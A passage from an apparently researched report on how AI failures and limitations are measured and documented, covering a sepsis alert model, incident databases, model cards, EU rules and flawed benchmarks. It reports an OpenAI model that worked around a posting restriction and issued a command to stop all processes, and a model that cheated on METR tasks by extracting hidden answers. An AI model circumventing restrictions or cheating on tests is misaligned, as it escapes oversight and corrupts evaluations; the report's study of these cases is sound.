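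net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, TP is the number of ill patients the model flags (true positives), and FP is the number of healthy patients it flags (false positives). The threshold *t* is the risk at which one would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 0.25, so four false positives cancel out one true positive. Alerting on nobody produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is zero.

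Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 60 of them along with 270 of the 900 healthy patients. With *t* at 20%, its net benefit is

60/1,000 − (270/1,000) × 0.25 = 0.06 − 0.0675 = −0.0075

The model ranks patients better than chance, since it flags 60% of the ill and only 30% of the healthy. But the hospital would still do better with no alerts at all. (Alerting on everyone would be much worse, at −0.125.)

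Rearranging the formula shows that the net benefit is above zero only if the share of flagged patients who are ill is higher than *t*. In this example, 60 of the 330 flagged patients are ill, or 18%, which is below the 20% threshold. Similarly, the model beats alerting on everyone only if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is lower than *t*. Here, 40 of the 670 unflagged patients are ill, or 6%. The model is therefore useful only to someone who would act at a risk between 6% and 18%.

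For the Michigan results, the same calculation gives a range from 5.4% to 12.1%. Whether that is good enough depends on what staff do in response to an alert. For a patient with a 7% risk, a quick check by a nurse may be worthwhile, but a course of strong antibiotics may not be. The calculation favors the model because it counts every correct alert as a gain. If only the 183 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics are counted, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

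Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend comparing models over a range of thresholds, because clinicians and patients differ in how they weigh the harms. A model's usefulness can also vary between hospitals. *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19* tested how well a score based on vital signs, combined with the patient's age, predicted death or intensive care within 14 days. At most sites, using the score was slightly better than treating everyone or nobody for thresholds between 25% and 60%. At two sites, it was worse than treating nobody at thresholds above 40%.

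### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. The new version did better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

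The researchers set the alert threshold separately at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the cases it could score.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

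A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The site with the highest AUROC didn't have the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was rarer there. For a clinician who would act at a 20% risk, alerts at these settings would be worse than no alerts in Michigan, about the same as none at MetroHealth, and better than none at the other two sites.

The last column shows a limitation that the 60% figure doesn't reflect. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count isn't available yet, because the scores vary too much. The study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught in Michigan from 60% to 42%. This limitation would make a good published warning, because staff can see that a blood count is missing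 before they rely on the score.

The apparent accuracy also depends on what counts as a prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the new version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method takes one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. They then checked every hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

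The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but 0.62 may be unusually low. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also judged individual predictions over eight hours and got 0.84. They had trained the model on local records, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged results hour by hour, which excluded any accuracy the model gained from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. The two studies do not show how much each difference affected the scores.

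Changing the definition of sepsis also changed the results. For the same scores on 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its inpatients.

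### How staff and alerts affect each other

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts so that staff don't start ignoring them. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this, and calculated that muting alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the total. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm silences a later alert, when the patient is becoming ill. The practical loss may be smaller than the drop in AUROC implies, since the first alert may already have led staff to watch the patient more closely. The model's scores were identical with and without muting, so testing the model alone could not have revealed this problem.

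An alert can also affect the data that researchers later use to judge it. The four-system study's definition of sepsis requires an order for a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may count as sepsis and the alert as correct. An untreated patient with sepsis does not count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the model's accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

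Hospitals can avoid the problem by running a model silently before turning on its alerts, as Dutta's and Tuttle's teams did, but a silent test can't show how staff will respond. None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### Failures in long chains of action

A general-purpose model that works alone for hours can fail through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that the company built for very long tasks and was trying out internally. OpenAI paused access after the model behaved in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.

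Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around. In one case, its instructions were to post results only on an internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restriction blocking it. Tests designed for shorter tasks gave models less opportunity to do this, and controls that approve or block single actions could miss the combined effect of a series of actions.

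OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed, with tasks closer in length and kind to real use. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. To check the changes, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that those they missed were all low in severity. It then restored limited access.

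OpenAI's account is good evidence that these failures can happen and that the old tests missed them, but much weaker evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't give the number of sessions, incidents or reruns, so readers can't calculate a failure rate before or after the changes. The reruns also came from known incidents, which may well be the situations the safeguards handle best. A fresh set of long tasks would serve as a confirmation set.

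The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One action rated "low-severity" was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. A developer that rates incidents by their actual harm should say so, and separately report the harm they could have caused.

### What incident records leave out

Most organisations do not publish accounts like OpenAI's. Outsiders often rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports of harm involving AI. These records can show that a failure has happened in real use and how severe it was. They can't show how often it happens, because the number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

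recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts mix together how much a system is used, how often incidents occur per use, and what share of them is recorded. Suppose a database records 50 incidents one year and 100 the next, while use of the system triples. Incidents per use have fallen by a third if the share recorded stayed the same, but risen by a third if that share halved.

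Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when periods are compared. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out why the bias may not be constant: public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. In companies' own disclosures, a long list of incidents may come from a careful developer, since a company that invests more in detecting misuse will have more of it to report.

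The kind of harm also affects whether anyone records it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that its sources over-represent sudden and alarming events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a newspaper would report. People may also hide what happened, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) observes about unauthorised AI use at work and in universities.

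Mengesha and colleagues studied US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and tried to distinguish this use from the harm that occurred during it. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It had 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all of them from two entries that each described many cases. The database therefore couldn't be used to establish a trend.

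Mengesha and colleagues used user statistics and figures published by OpenAI to estimate that relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. They estimated that harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even as the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. However, the shares came from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. The true totals could therefore be far lower. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, but their own model gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

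Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the existing laws are narrow. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and the most extreme events, and neither requires publication. Reports under these laws should depend less on journalists, but a company still has to recognise an incident and class it as serious. The reports would also have to include the number of uses for anyone to calculate an incident rate.

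### Turning an incident into a published limitation

A developer first has to establish what happened, in which version of the system, and under what conditions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Public incident databases rarely contain this information because they include only what people have published or volunteered.

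The next step is to describe the failure in a way that others can test. From OpenAI's case, a developer might propose that "on long tasks, the model follows instructions in the task's materials when they conflict with the user's". One incident can't confirm that description, so the developer needs new tasks with such a conflict, some short and some long, along with similar tasks that have none. If the model fails equally often on short tasks, the description shouldn't mention length. To estimate how often users will encounter the problem, the developer can review a random sample of real sessions, including those that nobody complained about.

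The published limitation should then name the condition under which the system fails. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors, and counted an incident as covered if the filing mentioned the relevant type of risk. The study cautions that a match doesn't mean the filing adequately described what happened. A general warning such as "outputs may be inaccurate" could cover many incidents without helping anyone avoid them.

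A warning about a failure still matters after the developer releases a fix, because some organisations keep using the old version. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. The developer should keep the limitation documented for the affected version and send it to that version's users. It should also rerun the test that confirmed the failure on the new version and publish the result, even if the failure no longer occurs.

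## What model documentation reports about limitations

Most developers publish limitations in a model card, which describes one model, or a system card, which also covers the safeguards around it. These documents are most useful when they state the conditions under which a model fails, how often it fails in those conditions, and whether an alternative would do better. Researchers have surveyed thousands of cards, but they mostly recorded whether a card covered a topic, not whether a user could act on the information.

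### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with a template of nine sections. The most important section for limitations covers "factors", the conditions that might change a model's performance. Factors can be groups of people, the instrument that records the input (such as a type of camera), or the environment (such as poor light). Developers are supposed to report results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors.

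One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model predicted that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Results by age alone or by sex alone could have hidden this difference.

The other sample card compares a program that detects toxic comments with its previous version, which is one kind of baseline. But the template has no entry for baselines, so a developer could complete every section without checking whether a list of banned words would work as well.

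Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, later adopted the format. Its template keeps an entry for factors and puts bias, risks and limitations under one heading, but developers can leave these parts empty.

### System cards from the leading laboratories

The companies with the most capable models publish much longer documents. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared those for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, all released in 2025, which differed greatly in what they covered. The GPT-5 document had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations and tests for deception. The Claude 4.5 document gave the most detail about the model's behaviour when it acts on its own, while the Grok 4.1 document concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. If only one developer publishes a test for deception,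 readers can't compare how much the models deceive people.

Some of the results in these documents are more specific than a general warning. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported the share of the model's factual claims that contained errors, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. That share was 65% lower for the reasoning version than for o3, an earlier model. But this figure is an average over all kinds of questions, so users can't tell from it which answers to check.

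By contrast, OpenAI's July 2026 account of its model for very long tasks, described earlier, gives a context (long tasks in which the model meets a technical restriction) but no rate. A company deciding whether to let the model work overnight would need both.

### What the surveys counted

Four surveys give an idea of what ordinary model cards contain. The largest is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers the cards of models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Mamirov and colleagues looked at cards for a wider range of models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 general-purpose models with openly available weights that had the most downloads in January 2026.

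| Survey | Sample | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | A completed section on limitations | About 17% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 models | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Limitations described in detail, only mentioned, or absent | Often mentioned, rarely in depth |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 models | Fields specifically about safety | 75.2% |

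The difference between 4% and 75.2% isn't evidence that documentation improved between 2025 and 2026, because one survey covered small classifiers, many of them by individual developers, and the other covered the most popular general-purpose models. A documentation field about safety may also contain no limitations.

Kadasi and colleagues used the strictest procedure. Four people read every card and judged whether it gave full, partial or no information on each of 39 elements, and the majority judgment was final. They counted information in the wrong section as partial, so unusual headings don't explain why 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

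Most of these models have very few users, however. The 100 most popular accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads in the larger group from which the sample came. Only about 20 of the 500 cards had any information on limitations, so even if all 20 belonged to the top 100 models, about 80 of those widely used models would have had none.

Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90% of model cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Someone looking for a limitation may therefore have to read the whole card, and a program that searches for one heading will miss many limitations listed under others.

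Chae and colleagues searched each card for keywords in several categories of risk, and found at least one keyword about information security for 288 models and at least one about harmful bias for 183. These counts need the most care, because a keyword search can't distinguish "12 of 500 attacks succeeded" from "we have not tested security". Their description of the text is more informative. They report that safety sections frequently rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without giving the test procedure, the failure modes observed or the conditions in which safety gets worse.

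None of the four surveys recorded whether a card compared the model with a simpler alternative. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 claims of a related kind, that a compressed model, which is cheaper to run, performs about as well as the original. Seven of the claims came from official model cards or blogs. The audit separated claims that set a numerical margin in advance, as any claim of equivalence must, from those that only described the result afterwards, with or without a number. It concluded that these sources lack a reporting standard, although several of the claims are very probably correct.

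It also shows a risk of surveying documentation automatically. Language models extracted the details of each claim, and people settled disagreements between the models. A later review of the full texts found that one recorded quotation was not in its source but came from a table cell that had been turned into a sentence.

### Newer reporting formats

Some proposed formats focus on test results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports and proposes a short card with one row per test. Each row gives the ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and how the tester prompted the model. Other fields list the languages and types of input tested and any risk assessments by outsiders.

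The rows make gaps in testing easy to see, though these gaps are not known weaknesses. The safety section of the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, contains only "N.A.". The only language listed in the card for OLMo 2 is English, so a user who writes in Welsh knows that the reported scores may not apply.

The sample cards have no field for the conditions in which a model fails, results by subgroup, or a simpler baseline, though a developer could put these in the footnotes. A card could list 63 languages and still leave out the one in which the model does worst.

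*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so its system gathers published results automatically. It links each score to a specific part of a benchmark. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the advanced questions in MATH-500, a version of the test.

This structure can hold subgroup results if someone has published them. Some subgroups, such as programming languages, can also serve as contexts. Under the project's framework, which is based on a review of 52 papers, evaluators should also document baselines. The online system covers only part of the framework because Reuel and colleagues left out items that published documents are unlikely to contain.

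They then used the system to audit about 102,000 results for 5,816 models:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, all results came from a single party.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

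The last two figures are worrying together. Organisations often disagree when more than one of them reports a result, and readers almost never have a second result to check. (The cases with several results may not be typical, since people may be more likely to retest a model when a score looks doubtful.)

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for the technical staff of developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI. The draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. Item-level results help readers find limitations because they can calculate accuracy for subgroups the evaluator never considered. The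 draft mentions measuring worst-case behaviour only as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls for the NIST draft to go further. The researchers had tested 14 models, running every task five times. Repeated runs show whether an agent keeps failing on the same tasks or fails on different ones each time. If the tasks are the same, the developer can look for what they have in common and publish it as a context in which the agent fails. If they differ, the developer may be able to publish only a failure rate.

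They also recommend reporting how severe the failures are, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in a total score. In a customer service test, they used a language model to check full records of the agents' actions against a list of rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

A second document, NIST's AI 800-3, covers statistical analysis. In one example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument tasks, the models' results on the table problems varied less when they repeated a question but more from one question to another, so the errors were more concentrated in particular questions. Developers looking for a limitation they can describe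 would do better to start with the table problems.

NIST's newest draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. It presents a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own objectives. Those objectives will largely determine whether an assessment includes subgroups or a simpler baseline. NIST accepted comments on the draft until October 6, 2026.

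The July 2026 practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to covering all three. It advises evaluators to read records of failed runs and sort the failures into categories that they can track over time. It also advises them to measure the components of an ability separately, to consider a human or AI baseline, depending on the test's purpose, and to use worst-case statistics when assessing risk.

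However, the document covers only automated tests of models and leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who follows it will have much of the evidence needed for a limitation statement, but no guidance on how to write one.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants (Article 13 and Annex IV), and for general-purpose models (Annexes XI and XII).

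| Provision | Intended readers | Conditions of failure | Subgroup results | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Organisations that use the system | Yes, circumstances known or foreseeable that may reduce accuracy or create risks | Where appropriate, for the people on whom it will be used | Not required |
| Annex IV | Authorities | Yes, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Yes, accuracy for the people on whom it will be used | Not required |
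| Annex XI | Authorities, on request | Only for models with systemic risk, which must document how they look for limitations | Not required | Not required |
| Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | Not listed, though Article 53 requires enough information to understand the model's limitations | Not required | Not required |

Of the four provisions, Article 13 comes closest to requiring the kind of warning a user needs. For a sepsis model, it would require the provider to tell hospitals about known circumstances that reduce accuracy, such as a missing blood count. None of the four would require comparing the model with a simple score based on vital signs, or with sending no alerts.

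The most useful duties, those for high-risk systems, don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes a change to the EU AI Act that postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

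Many of the open-weight models that Chae and colleagues surveyed may not need the documents in Annexes XI and XII. The Act exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose such a risk, and their developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that results hold outside the test.

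### The cost of looking harder

As with the hazard lists and incident disclosures discussed earlier, a long list of failures may only reflect a thorough search. Suppose two models each have 40 failure modes, and each day of testing has a 5% chance of revealing any one of them. After 10 days, the first developer will have found about

40 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 16

of them. A second developer that tests for 60 days will have found about 38. If both publish everything they find, the first model looks more than twice as safe, although it has just as many failure modes and its developer doesn't know about 24 of them.

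Legal duties don't entirely remove this problem. Article 13 covers "known or foreseeable" circumstances, and a provider that tests less knows of fewer. The word "foreseeable" and the Act's separate testing requirements limit how far a provider can benefit from ignorance, but authorities would have to show what the provider should have foreseen.

Mamirov and colleagues suggest other reasons why developers document so little. Thorough documentation takes staff away from product development and may reveal methods to competitors, and the information is often scattered across teams. Users also have no practical way to check whether the documentation is complete. These explanations are plausible, but Mamirov and colleagues did not test them.

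Some evidence links more detailed documentation to greater use of a model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. This may only be because well-funded developers make better models and also write longer cards. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of documentation more directly by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Downloads tended to increase afterwards, but the association was moderate.

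Chae and colleagues found no such pattern among 500 models. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google, for example, used more of these keywords than Qwen. The results don't necessarily conflict, because all 500 models are popular and a longer card need not contain more about safety.

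None of these studies isolates the effect of disclosing a limitation. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model, but disclosed limitations were not among them. A longer card's code examples might attract users while its frank list of failures drives some away. Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure by adding a specific, confirmed limitation to a random half of a set of similar cards and comparing downloads.

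Reuel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about developers' behaviour from cases where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside organisations had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce a result, and the developers had supplied none. That is consistent with weak incentives, but part of the gap may arise because the project imports many results from testing software that records settings automatically, which outside organisations may be more likely to use.

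### Proposed remedies

Developers can address this most directly by publishing how much testing they did alongside the failures they found, including how many new failures each round uncovered. In the example, the second developer could report about 16 failure modes from the first ten days and only one from the last ten, while the first developer would have only the first 16 to report.

The number of days spent testing is a crude measure of how thorough a search for failures was, because a skilled team may find more in a day than a careless one in a month. The remaining failure modes may also be harder to find than those already found, so a search can seem complete too soon. The international network recommends keeping a record of every setting that evaluators tried and discarded. Readers would learn more from such a record than from the number of days, but the recommendation concerns attempts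 to get the best performance from a model and would need adapting for failure searches.

Comparing two independent searches can give a better idea of how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams each find 16 failure modes, and six appear on both lists. The second team has rediscovered 6/16 of the first team's findings. If it found the same share of all the failure modes, the total would be about 16 ÷ (6/16), or 43. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some failure modes are easy for everyone to find, and the method requires both teams to describe failures in the same way.

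Mamirov and colleagues took another approach, building a scoring system that gives developers credit for publishing a result whether or not it is flattering. Three language models judge whether public documents cover each topic in detail, only mention it, or leave it out. A developer that publishes a high deception rate gets more points than one that publishes nothing. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

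The scores show large gaps. Detailed information on deception is worth four points per model, so 50 models could have earned 200 points. They lost 148 of these, along with 124 of 200 for hallucinations. Part of the deception loss may not be a real gap, because the sample included vision models, and some of them may have no way to deceive anyone.

The scoring system gives three of its 100 points for bias and fairness tests, and none for naming the conditions in which a model fails or for comparing it with a simpler alternative. A developer writing to maximise its score would have little reason to include either. Scores also depend only on what the documents contain, so a detailed but false account could do well.

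Software that drafts model cards could reduce the work of documenting models. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models write cards from papers and code repositories. The models' drafts on ethical considerations were very similar, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. Automatic drafting can make published findings easier to locate, but it can't supply results for tests that nobody has run.

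Outsiders can supply some of the missing results if developers have a reason to respond. Dhar and colleagues propose that every evaluation report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team responsible for answering. Developers would publish their criteria and deadlines for reviewing challenges, and a confirmed finding would lead to a correction or further tests. A developer that searched too little for failures would risk having someone else publish them first.

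## How true reports of failure can mislead

A failure report can be accurate and still mislead readers about a system. The test may have rejected correct answers, or the result may depend on a scoring rule that few readers notice. The model may be years out of date, or it may have misbehaved only in a scenario that testers built to make it misbehave.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model is given a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the project's code. It solves the problem if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

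OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. |
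| Tests check for things the description leaves out | 26 | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three. |
| Other | 7 | |

In both examples, a model can meet every requirement in the description and still fail because of how the test is written. Such a failure isn't evidence of whether the model can program.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a capable model had trouble with, which is where bad tests are most likely to occur. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. But their share of the best models' failures could be much larger. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems. If it fails all 82 flawed ones, they account for about 86% of its failures.

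Models also pass for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original solutions or details of the descriptions, so those models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit doesn't show whether memorised answers raise scores more than bad tests lower them.

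OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and flagged 286, and that OpenAI reviewed only those. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This figure is a share of the whole benchmark, so the figure to compare it with is the 16% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%. (Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI selected the problems for review in different ways.)

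Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. They have reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but if all the broken tasks, 34.1% of the benchmark, were impossible, no model could score above 65.9%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. By the engineers' count, this was the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, too small a share to explain the difference. Models must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or vague descriptions, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

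OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the SWE-bench Verified audit includes worked examples of the flaws, which others can check. Its evidence of memorised answers also counts against OpenAI's own scores.

### A scoring rule that changes the result

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

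The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, but it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried them honestly. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which is the most it could have solved honestly. Leaving out the tasks it cheated on gives 57%. This assumes it would have honestly solved the same share of them as of the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck.

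For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also warns that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact task wording, so different instructions might have produced a different range.

The rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus. Depending on the rule, the same runs could support a true report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to match a competitor or a true report of the opposite.

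METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The 11.3-hour figure combines two failure modes, being unable to finish a task and breaking the task's rules. A company might respond to the first by giving the model shorter tasks, but that wouldn't necessarily help with the second, which calls for closer supervision. Anyone who reports the figure should also report how many failures were cheating attempts.

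### Old results cited against new models

In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that models that could answer questions about a passage failed when a simple algorithm altered the passage in a way that didn't fool people. Bowman found that researchers kept citing this result for years, often without mentioning which models had failed. One award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

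By then, much better models were available. The table gives each model's F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, on ordinary passages and on Jia and Liang's two altered sets:

| Model | Year | Ordinary passages | Altered passages (two sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 and 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 and 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 and 77 |

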